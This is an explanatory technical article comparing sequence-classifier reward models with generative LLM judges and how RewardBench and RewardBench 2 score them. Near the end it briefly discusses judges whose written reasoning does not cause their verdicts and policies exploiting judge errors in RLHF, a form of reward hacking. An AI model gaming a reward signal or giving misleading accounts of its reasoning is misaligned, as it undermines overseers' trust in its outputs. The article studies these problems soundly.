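# Sequence-Classifier Reward Models and Generative Judges: How Each Is Evaluated and What Each Reveals

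## Reward models, language-model judges and the benchmarks that test them

A reward model is a program that scores or ranks answers to a prompt by how good, or how preferred, they are. Most reward models are built from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The two main designs are sequence classifiers, which output a single number for an answer, and generative judges, which write a verdict in words. A separate program then extracts a choice or a rating from the judge's text. Public benchmarks rank both designs in the same table.

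### What reward models are for

The best-known use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that fits a language model to human preferences. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model on people's choices and use its scores in place of human judgments. The language model being trained, known as the policy, produces an answer. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

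*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses of reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user receives the one with the highest reward, without any change to the model. In data filtering, developers generate many answers to a set of prompts, rank them with the reward model and keep the best for further training. In every case, the reward model's flaws carry over to the results, so a reward model that overrates long answers leads to long answers.

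Reward models are trained on preference data. A human labeller typically sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, sometimes with a grade for how much better it is (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Language models now do much of the labelling too. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the pairs in one training set of about 270,000 that Malik and colleagues used.

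People often disagree about such pairs. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators agreed with each other no more often than that. This is a large part of why newer benchmarks use pairs in which one answer is verifiably wrong.

### Sequence classifiers

To build a sequence classifier (classifier for short), developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear layer that has one output. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added a layer that converts the model's internal representation of the end-of-response token into a number. The classifier takes the prompt and answer together, runs once, and outputs this number as the reward. Classifiers range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters,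 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Surveys such as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) call them discriminative reward models.

Preference data contains no numbers, only choices, so training needs a bridge from one to the other. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ as

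$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training then searches for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

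If a classifier gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the margin, or difference between the scores, is 1.5. The classifier therefore assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the probability of that choice would be only about 0.18, the loss would be about 1.70, and the correction to the parameters would be larger. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

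The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so any pair 1.5 apart, such as 102.0 and 100.5, would produce the same 0.82. The loss also does not tie the scale on one prompt to the scale on another, so a 3.0 for a poem does not necessarily indicate a better response than a 1.0 for a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating its output as an absolute measurement.

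Some classifiers are trained by regression on scores for several attributes of an answer. Like other classifiers, they output numbers from a trained layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this family and notes that some of its members, including ArmoRM, have at times led the main leaderboard.

### Generative judges

A generative judge (judge for short) uses a language model without replacing any of its parts. It takes instructions, the user's prompt and one or more answers as ordinary text, and generates ordinary text in response. That response should include a verdict, such as a letter for the better answer or a rating out of ten.

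The simplest version is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that is given only instructions for judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularized this approach as "LLM-as-a-judge". It reported that strong models of the time agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The wording of the instructions is part of the system, so the same model with two different prompts is effectively two judges. For example, *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one prompt that asks only for a preference and another that asks the model to write its own reference answer, analyse both candidates and then decide.

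A trained judge is a generative judge that developers have fine-tuned on judging data. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM, Prometheus and Auto-J among the earlier ones. The HelpSteer3-Preference team used reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes a critique of an answer and then a score. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had worked well as the base of the team's classifier but did not work as the base of its judge, so the team had to switch to a model that reasons at length before it responds. This suggests that classifiers and generative judges draw on different abilities.

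The two designs overlap slightly. In *GRAM* (2025), a language model compares two answers by predicting a label token, and the reward comes from the probability of that label. The paper classes the model as generative, although no program has to interpret a written verdict.

Leaderboards also include implicit-reward models. These are chat models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their reward for answer y to prompt x is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give to the answer, and β is a scaling factor. This formula omits a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

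### How a benchmark item works

An item in a reward-model benchmark consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and one or more rejected answers. The reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer above all the rejected ones, and its accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 10.

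One mathematics item from Malik and colleagues gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen answer is "acute scalene". The three rejected answers all conclude that the triangle is obtuse, two of them by claiming that 80 is greater than 90. The rejected answers are fluent and laid out in steps, so a reward model that responds mainly to presentation has little basis for preferring the correct one.

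The first widely used benchmark of this kind was RewardBench. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle known as Ai2, released it on 20 March 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, so random guessing scores 50%. Four sections make up the core:

- Chat (358 prompts) pairs clearly better with clearly worse replies to open-ended requests.
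- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and near misses, such as a polished reply to a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) covers both requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code and mathematics against versions with errors, and in the code pairs the difference may come down to one or two tokens.

The launch post, Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), reported results for over 30 models and described code for two types, classifiers and DPO models. Both types score each answer, and the benchmark determines a win by comparing the two scores. A later version of the paper covers more than 80 models and includes generative judges in its table. The leaderboard's description on Hugging Face defines these judges as models prompted to choose between two answers.

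RewardBench is now mostly of historical interest. Its maintainers have frozen the original leaderboard and warned that many of the top models had trained on unintentionally contaminated data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

### RewardBench 2

Much of the same team released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier test sets. In all but one domain, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. This lower baseline leaves more room between the scores of weak and strong models.

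It is also a harder test, on which models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The format alone explains some of the drop. A model that won 90% of its pairwise comparisons would win only about 73% of four-way items if the three comparisons in each item were independent. That figure is only a rough guide, because the comparisons are not fully independent and the prompts differ as well.

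| Domain | Prompts | What it tests | How the authors established which answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Detecting hallucinations and other factual errors | Two language models label each answer and must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Checking an exact constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Small programs check the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Telling correct from incorrect solutions, from school to college level | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
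| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying as the request warrants | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Preferring an answer that addresses the question | Rejected answers respond to an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Treating several correct answers as roughly equal, and all of them as better than wrong ones | Manual check |

Prompted judges produced the labels for Factuality, which makes up a quarter of the prompts, and the authors spot-checked them. The benchmark therefore ranks judges partly against labels that judges produced. Some of the answers marked as right are also debatable. In one Safety item, a user wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the chosen answer is a refusal.

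The final score averages the six domain scores without weighting them by number of items, so one item in precise instruction following affects it about three times as much as one item in Focus.

The Ties domain has its own scoring rule because its questions have several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should rank all of them above "brown" without strongly preferring any one of them. The domain score combines two checks: whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores red at 3.0, green at 2.6 and brown at 1.0 passes both. These checks require a score for every answer. A judge that sees several answers and only names the best one doesn't produce those scores, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses judges this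 way, drops the Ties items and keeps the other 1,763.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts performance in best-of-N sampling and RLHF. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark average had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-N result on seven other tests. The score was a much worse predictor for RLHF. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a suite of tests. A reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised that average to 60.2, while another with a score of 72.9 raised it only to 54.5, apparently because it derived from a different line of models than the policy did. All 17 were classifiers that the team had trained itself, so the experiment provides no evidence about judges in RLHF.

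RewardBench 2 is still in use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists item-level results for 188 models and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated. The public leaderboard shows an average and six domain scores for each model, in the same format for classifiers and judges. A classifier's scores come from a trained layer and a comparison of numbers, while a judge's depend on a prompt, generated text and a program that finds the verdict in that text. It is unclear whether we can learn anything about how one type produces its scores from a score for the other, even if other people can reproduce that score exactly.

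## How each type turns a benchmark item into a score

Ai2's public code for RewardBench runs classifiers and judges through separate scripts. The first version of the benchmark uses `run_rm.py` for classifiers, `run_dpo.py` for DPO models and `run_generative.py` for judges. RewardBench 2 uses `run_v2.py` for models that output numbers and `run_generative_v2.py` for judges. Such code, usually called a harness, formats the items, runs the model, reads its output and computes the benchmark score.

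In an invented example item, the prompt is "A rice dish for 4 people needs 300 g of rice. How much rice do 6 people need?" The chosen answer gives 450 g, and the three rejected answers give 400 g, 500 g and 600 g. Each answer includes a line of working, and all four are equally well written.

### The classifier's path

The harness first builds four texts, each containing the question and one answer. It has to format them with the chat template that the classifier's developers used in training. The template uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and it differs between model families. Ai2's code normally uses the template that comes with the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but for some older models the user has to name a template in the command. If the template is wrong, the classifier outputs a score without triggering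 an error, but the score is for a text in a layout it wasn't trained on.

The tokenizer then converts each text into a list of token numbers. In most modern language models, a token's internal representation reflects only that token and the ones before it, so only the final token's representation covers the whole answer. The classifier's linear layer therefore uses the representation at the end of the text, usually that of an end-of-sequence token. If the harness leaves this token out, the layer uses the representation of a full stop or a last word, which it was not trained to score. The version notes in Ai2's RewardBench repository list a fix for an end-of-sequence bug of this kind, which affected models with templates from FastChat, an open-source library.

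Next, the model runs once on each text. Write h(x, y) for the final token's representation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The linear layer multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Suppose the scores are 2.1 for the 450 g answer, 1.4 for 500 g, 0.3 for 400 g and −0.8 for 600 g. The chosen answer, 450 g, has the highest score, so the item counts as correct and adds 1 to the total. If the 500 g answer had scored 2.2, the item would add 0.

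Some models output a cost, where lower is better, so the harness has to reverse the sign before comparing scores. Ai2's version notes mention a fix for one of these, the Beaver cost model.

A classifier needs 7,052 runs for the 1,763 prompts outside the Ties domain. Malik and colleagues report that the whole benchmark takes about 8 minutes with an average model of 8 billion parameters. To save time, the harness processes texts in batches, which can introduce numerical errors. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes results that changed with the batch size.

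### The judge's path in selection mode

In selection mode, the judge receives the question and all four answers in one prompt and names the best. Ai2's code runs judges this way by default.

The harness starts by filling in an instruction template. *Evaluations/Judge The Responses*, a page on the data platform Oxen.ai, shows a common template for comparing two answers. The template contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, give a short explanation before the verdict, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The code does not enforce these instructions, so whether the model follows them has to be tested.

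The harness must also put the answers in some order. Judges tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt (position bias), so harnesses often shuffle the answers instead of using a fixed order. Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, documents a version in which the item determines the shuffle, so a second run presents the answers in the same order. If the shuffle labels the rice item's answers A (500 g), B (600 g), C (450 g) and D (400 g), the correct verdict is C, the label for 450 g.

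The finished prompt then goes through the judge's chat template and tokenizer. For a commercial model, this happens on the provider's servers, outside the harness's control. The provider may also run a content filter, and Malik and colleagues note that such filters may have blocked some requests in the Safety domain.

The judge now generates its response one token at a time. The result depends on settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), the maximum length and whether the model reasons at length first. ModelScope, Alibaba's platform for sharing models, documents another harness for RewardBench 2, with example settings of a temperature of 0.1, a limit of 2,048 tokens and reasoning switched on. A judge that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit stops without giving a verdict.

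A program then has to find the verdict in the text. Most harnesses use pattern matching, so small differences in wording matter. For example, one judging script on Hugging Face looks for a rating in double square brackets and has a backup pattern for single ones. Neither pattern would match "8/10" inside the brackets, so a clear rating in that form would be lost. The backup pattern has a worse problem, because numbers in single square brackets also occur in citations and code. If a judge omitted the double brackets but quoted `items[3]` from an answer, the script could record a rating of 3 that the judge never gave, without marking the item as faulty.

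Finally, the harness converts the label back to an answer. In the rice example, C stands for 450 g, which is the chosen answer, so the item adds 1. If the code shuffled the answers but always counted A as correct, even a perfect judge would score about 25%, the same as random guessing.

Some responses, such as "Both A and C are reasonable", contain no verdict that the program can find. The harness needs a rule for these invalid outputs. It can count the item as wrong, give it the expected score of a random guess, run the judge again or drop the item.

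Whether a harness drops missing items or counts them as wrong can change a score a lot. In results from September 2025, ModelScope reports 1,817 valid items out of 1,865 for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model. The model scored 46.56% overall but 74.07% on Ties. These percentages work out exactly if all 48 missing items came from Ties and the model got 40 of the other 54 right. In that case, counting the missing items as wrong would have lowered the Ties score to 40 out of 102, or about 39%.

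### Rating mode and partial credit

In rating mode, the harness sends the judge four separate prompts, each with the question and one answer, and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. It then compares the ratings the same way as classifier scores. The `--score_w_ratings` option in Ai2's code turns on this mode.

Suppose the judge gives 9 to the correct answer, 450 g, and 9, 7 and 6 to the wrong answers, 500 g, 400 g and 600 g. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties at the top, so the rice item adds 0.5 because the correct answer shares the highest rating with one other answer. If the correct answer were in a three-way tie at the top, the item would add 0.33, and in a four-way tie it would add 0.25. If the correct answer had received 7 and two wrong answers had received 9, the item would add 0.

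The credit is what a judge would get on average by breaking the tie at random, so it can't gain by giving many identical ratings. A judge that rated every answer 8 would score 25%, the same as guessing.

Other rules are possible and can produce very different totals. Suppose a judge rates the chosen answer highest on 60% of items, ties it with one wrong answer for the top score on 20%, and rates a wrong answer highest on the remaining 20%. Partial credit gives this judge 70%. Counting ties as wrong would give 60%, and requiring only that no wrong answer score higher would give 80%. Some tools avoid ties by other means. For example, Ai2's code can combine the verdicts of several judges but requires an odd number of them.

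Ties are hard to avoid on a ten-point scale. Even if a judge spread its ratings evenly and independently over all ten values, four answers would receive four different ratings only about half the time (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 / 10,000 = 0.504). A judge that gives only 7s, 8s and 9s must give at least two of the four answers the same rating. Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give several answers to the same prompt the same rating.

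Such ties appear to decide few of the published results. In Stanford AIMS Lab's item-level data, about 2% of the RewardBench 2 results are fractions, which stand for ties. The share is presumably higher among judges in rating mode, because the data also include classifiers, which should rarely give two answers exactly the same score. For the first RewardBench, which has only two answers per item, the lab puts judge ties at under 1%.

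Malik and colleagues tried both modes on each judge and reported the better result, reasoning that nobody has settled how best to prompt a judge. This gives each judge two chances at a good score, while a classifier gets one. The choice is reasonable if the aim is to show what each judge can do, but two judges' scores on the leaderboard may come from different tasks.

### How the Ties domain is scored

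The two checks in the Ties domain depend on two quantities. Let C be the set of correct answers to a prompt and W the set of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{gap} = \min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y)$$

$$\text{spread} = \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

The gap is the lowest score among the correct answers minus the highest score among the wrong ones. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers. A reward model passes the first check if the gap is above zero and the second if the gap is larger than the spread. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two results.

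Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number below 10", with four correct answers (2, 3, 5 and 7) and one wrong answer (9).

| Reward model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 (wrong) | Gap | Spread | Gap above zero? | Gap larger than spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with even scores | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier with a strong preference for 7 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | Yes | No |
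| Judge in rating mode | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Judge that misses the error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The classifier that strongly prefers 7 would still score every correct answer above every wrong one. In RLHF, however, it would push the policy towards always answering 7 more strongly than it would push it away from answering 9. Malik and colleagues added the check on the spread for this reason.

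Both checks compare differences between scores on the same prompt, so multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten or adding 50 to each would not change the result.

Coarse ratings have an advantage on Ties items. A judge loses part of its credit when it gives identical ratings on an ordinary item, but on a Ties item, identical ratings for the correct answers reduce their spread to zero, which improves the score as long as the wrong answers are rated lower. A judge's scores on Ties and on the other domains therefore measure partly different things.

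Selection mode doesn't produce the scores that these checks need, and a Ties prompt may have more than 20 answers. Ai2's code therefore uses rating mode for judges in the Ties domain, even when the user has chosen selection mode for the others. As a result, a judge's published average can combine five domains scored in selection mode with one scored in rating mode.

The ModelScope harness instead reports simple accuracy on Ties. It also averages over items, while the official score averages over domains. The best model in its results, Qwen3-Max-Preview, has an overall accuracy of 80.27%, but the average of its six domain scores is 77.95%. Two harnesses can therefore produce totals more than two points apart from the same verdicts.

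### Components of the two paths

The table below lists the parts that can affect a score. The list is longer for judges because their harness needs a prompt that contains the question and a way to interpret the written reply.

| Used by | Component | What happens if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Prompts, answers and labels | The benchmark rewards wrong answers |
| Both | Chat template and tokenizer | The model receives text in an unfamiliar layout |
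| Both | Language model weights and numerical precision | Scores or verdicts change, usually on close items |
| Both | Averaging over items and domains | The total changes although the item results don't |
| Classifiers and judges in rating mode | Comparison of numbers and the Ties metric | Correct scores lead to wrong results |
| Classifier only | Final token position | The linear layer reads the wrong representation |
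| Classifier only | Weights of the linear layer | Scores are close to random if the software fails to load them |
| Classifier only | Direction of the scale | The worst answer wins |
| Judge only | Instruction template | The model judges by different criteria |
| Judge only | Order of answers (selection mode) | Position bias raises or lowers accuracy |
| Judge only | Temperature, length limit and reasoning setting | Verdicts vary between runs or don't appear |
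| Judge only | Text extraction | The program misses or misreads the verdict |
| Judge only | Conversion of labels to answers (selection mode) | Correct verdicts count as wrong |
| Judge only | Rule for invalid outputs | The same judge text produces a different score |

Classifiers and judges both use a chat template, but they use it differently. For a classifier, the template puts the question in the user's turn and the answer in the assistant's turn, as in a normal conversation. For a judge, the question and the answers all go in one user message, and the judge then writes the assistant's turn. A mistake in the template can therefore show up with only one of the two types.

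### What a single number per answer guarantees

Some properties of a classifier follow from the form of its output, regardless of how well it was trained. The most basic is that it ranks answers consistently, because each answer's score is a number. If it scores 450 g above 500 g and 500 g above 400 g, it must also score 450 g above 400 g. It therefore gets a four-way item right exactly when it would score the chosen answer above each of the three rejected answers in separate pairs.

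Selection mode has no such guarantee. A judge might choose 450 g over 500 g, 500 g over 400 g, and 400 g over 450 g. It might also choose 450 g from the full set of four but prefer 500 g when shown only those two. Four-way results therefore don't determine how a judge would do on pairs, which have to be tested separately.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A program that scored answers by length would be perfectly consistent but nearly useless. Consistency can also be a limitation when the labels come from people with different tastes. Suppose one labeller ranks three poems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, which no set of scores can match. This hardly matters for the rice question, because it has one right answer and a cycle could only be a mistake.

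The order of presentation can't affect a classifier either, because each answer goes through the model separately. The score for 450 g is the same whether the harness runs that answer first or last, apart from any numerical faults. But a judge in selection mode receives all four answers together, and each of the 24 possible orders is a different input.

Shuffling the answers stops position bias from systematically raising or lowering a judge's score. Suppose a judge picks the first of four answers on 20% of items regardless of content, and is right 80% of the time on the rest. If the harness always put the chosen answer first, the judge would score 84%. If it always put the chosen answer last, the judge would score 64%. With shuffling, the judge scores 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 80% = 69%. The bias remains, so the verdict on a single item may still depend on where the chosen answer was placed. This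 is also why ModelScope's harness reports how often the judge picked each position. With shuffled answers and no bias, the four counts should be roughly equal.

Running the judge in more than one order takes more compute but provides more information. AG2, a framework for building AI agents, runs each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the two verdicts agree. If one of the two outputs is invalid, Together AI, a cloud provider, lets the remaining verdict decide and flags the item. The item stays in the results but has no protection from position bias. With four answers, a full check would need all 24 orders, but four rotations would put every answer in every position once.

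Finally, any part of a classifier's score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Suppose a classifier gives every answer to a cooking question an extra 5 points. Write c(x) for this bonus and s(x, y) for the rest of the score. Then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = [c(x) + s(x,y_1)] - [c(x) + s(x,y_2)] = s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)$$

and the bonus has no effect on which answer wins. It has no effect on the Bradley-Terry loss either, so training on pairs does nothing to remove it. A benchmark that compares answers to the same prompt can't detect it. This could be a problem in data filtering, for example, if a developer kept every answer with a score above 3 regardless of the prompt and ended up with far too many recipes.

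Rating mode gives judges most of these properties. Each prompt contains only one answer, so answer order can't affect the rating, and the ratings from one run form a consistent ranking with ties. At temperatures above zero, though, another run may produce a different ranking. The cancellation is also incomplete because the scale has a maximum and a minimum. If a judge adds 2 points to every answer about cooking on a scale that stops at 10, two cooking answers that would otherwise get 9 and 8 both get 10, and the difference between them disappears.

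Rating mode loses fine distinctions between answers, but its scores don't depend on the order of the answers. Selection mode lets the judge compare the answers directly, which may help when they differ in one detail, such as a single number in the working. Only measuring both modes on the same items can show which effect is larger.

### Exceptions to these rules

The guarantees depend on how a model takes in answers and how the harness reads the result, so they don't exactly match the division into classifiers and judges. Lambert and colleagues tested PairRM, a 400-million-parameter classifier that takes two answers at once. Models like this output a number for the comparison, so they can have position bias. For example, such a model might prefer whichever answer comes first, giving 450 g a 62% chance of being better than 500 g when 450 g is first, but giving 500 g a 55% chance when the order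 is reversed.

Averaging the two orders removes the result's dependence on order. The model gives 450 g a 62% chance in one order and a 45% chance in the other, for an average of 53.5%. Cycles are still possible because each pair has its own number, and the numbers for different pairs need not be consistent with each other.

If a harness has access to a generative judge's token probabilities, it can use them instead of the written verdict. The judge assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, so in selection mode the harness can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. This avoids most problems with text extraction and always produces a winner, but position bias remains because all four answers are still in the prompt.

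In rating mode, the harness can average the judge's ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the 450 g answer an 80% chance of a 9 and a 20% chance of an 8, and the 500 g answer a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of an 8. If the harness reads only the most likely rating, both answers get a 9 and the item adds 0.5. The weighted averages are 8.8 and 8.6, so the 450 g answer wins outright. Sampling several ratings for each answer and averaging them gives a similar result but takes more computation. It also works with commercial models whose providers don't reveal probabilities.

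Like a classifier, a judge in rating mode with averaged probabilities gives each answer one finely graded number, independent of the other answers. The remaining difference is that the judge's number comes from the probabilities of ordinary words under a written instruction, while a classifier's comes from a layer that developers trained to score answers.

### What written reasoning adds

A classifier computes its score in a single run of the model. A judge that writes before it decides runs the model once for each new token, and each run can draw on all the text so far. On the rice question, the judge can write that 300 divided by 4 is 75, then that 75 times 6 is 450, and then look for the answer that matches. A classifier would have to do an equivalent calculation internally or rely on cues in the text that often accompany correct answers. This is the main reason to expect reasoning to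 help with mathematics and with exact constraints that the judge can check step by step.

Reasoning also brings new sources of variation. If the temperature is above zero, the judge may write different working on each run, and a slip in the working can change the verdict. Let q be the full judge prompt, z the written reasoning and v the verdict. The probability of a verdict is an average over everything that the judge might write first:

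$$P(v \mid q) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\, P(v \mid q, z)$$

A single run uses only one z from this sum. Averaging the probabilities of the verdict tokens, as in the example above, doesn't fully solve this, because those probabilities depend on the particular reasoning that came before them.

The formula also shows why a judge's stated reason may not be the cause of its verdict. The last term depends on both z and q, and q contains the answers, including their order and length. A judge can therefore write a careful comparison and still favour C because it is the longest answer. Some templates ask for the verdict before the explanation, in which case the explanation can't have caused the verdict.

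A developer could edit the reasoning to test whether it affects the verdict. If the edited calculation gave 500 g and the judge still chose the 450 g answer, the calculation evidently didn't determine the verdict. If the judge switched to the 500 g answer, that would be good evidence that the calculation influenced the verdict, though other features of the prompt might still influence it too.

Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure a judge's reasoning, so a judge that picks the 450 g answer because "it gives the most detailed explanation" gets the same credit as one that did the arithmetic. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that current judges often reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons because their developers train and evaluate them on the verdict alone. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", although the term more commonly refers to a model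 that behaves well in training to hide different goals. The paper proposes an additional metric, Rationale Consistency, to assess the reasoning itself.

A judge's bad reasons do no harm when it only has to rank four fixed answers and its verdict is right. In RLHF, however, the policy keeps producing new answers, and a judge that rewards detailed explanations will soon have to score detailed explanations of wrong results. Wang and colleagues make this argument about generalization, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about judges that learn from machine-written reasoning. Nobody can guarantee that this reasoning is correct, so a policy may exploit its errors.

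## Which model types fill the leaderboards

Classifiers and judges fail at different steps, so the mix of models on a leaderboard affects which faults can distort its scores. In the June 2025 results for RewardBench 2, about a third of the entries, including the one in first place, are judges, whose scores can be affected by faults in prompts and text extraction.

### The original RewardBench

For the 2024 paper, Lambert and colleagues tested over 80 models and listed the 20 best open ones. Going by the models' names and published training methods, eight were classifiers, nine were DPO models and three were judges. Classifiers took the first seven places, led by ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 with 89.0. The best DPO model came eighth with 77.4. The two best judges were Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, a prompted judge that came eleventh with 75.4, and Prometheus 8x7B v2.0, a trained judge that came twelfth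 with 75.3.

One of the eight classifiers, pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B, compares two answers at once. The leaderboard's description on Hugging Face has a separate label for such models, "custom classifier". Lambert and colleagues explain that DPO models were the largest group because the method is simple and many developers had used it.

The table leaves out models available only through a provider's service, such as GPT-4. Outsiders can't reliably reproduce scores for such a model, because the provider may change or withdraw the model. The 13.6-point gap between the best classifier and the best judge is therefore between open models, and the strongest judges of 2024 may have done much better.

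The ranks also depend on how the benchmark weights its sections. The overall score includes four core sections and a fifth, at half weight, made up of test sets from older preference datasets. The training portions of those datasets are public, and the maintainers halved the section's weight partly to limit the benefit of training on them. The eight classifiers score between 71 and 76 on this section, and the nine DPO models score between 48 and 56. Without this section, the best DPO model would move up from eighth to sixth.

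Prometheus has no score for the fifth section, so its total averages only the other four. If every model's total averaged only those four sections, Prometheus would drop from twelfth to eighteenth among these 20 models, and Llama 3 70B Instruct would drop from eleventh to fifteenth.

Newer classifiers soon passed ArmoRM. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists the September 2025 leaderboard ranks of ten open reward models, all classifiers. The highest is QRM-Gemma-2-27B in third place, and ArmoRM is 24th. The ten are in a different order on RewardBench 2, so these ranks presumably come from the original RewardBench. The list covers only models studied in the paper, so it doesn't show what share of the leaderboard was classifiers.

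By then, small differences in rank meant little. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, the blogger zhilin123 (2025) estimated that only about 95% of the benchmark's labels are correct, so a model that scores near 95% may hold its rank because of luck on a few items. If all 2,985 items counted equally, a half-point lead would amount to about 15 items. Stanford AIMS Lab marks the benchmark as saturated, and its database held results for 118 systems on it in September 2026.

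### RewardBench 2 in June 2025

The table that Malik and colleagues published with RewardBench 2 includes commercial models and has 25 rows, eight for judges and 17 for classifiers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted judge, leads with 77.2, and the best classifier, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scores 76.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank fourth and seventh.

Six of the 17 classifiers are the team's own. Without them, judges would make up 8 of 19 rows, or 42% instead of 32%.

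| Table | Rows | Classifiers | Judges | DPO models | Judges in the top ten | Best classifier | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2024, open models only | 20 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 89.0 | 75.4 |
| RewardBench 2, June 2025 | 25 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| RewardBench 2, June 2025, without Ai2's own models | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 76.7 | 77.2 |

Judges did much better in the 2025 table, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the benchmark and the rule about which models could appear had both changed. All eight judges there are commercial, so a table limited to open models would have contained no judges.

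The 0.5-point lead is also too small to establish that Gemini is the better reward model, because a different sample of prompts would have produced slightly different scores. If we treat each prompt as an independent draw, and the Ties domain like the others, the standard error of Gemini's average is about 1.1 points. It is this large mostly because small domains count as much as large ones in the average.

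The table has 25 rows but limited variety. The eight judges are all general-purpose models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none was trained specifically as a judge. The 17 classifiers all have open weights and derive from two model families, 13 from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 and four from Google's Gemma 2. Because all the judges are commercial and none of the classifiers is, the table can't be used to separate the effect of being a judge from the effect of being a large commercial model.

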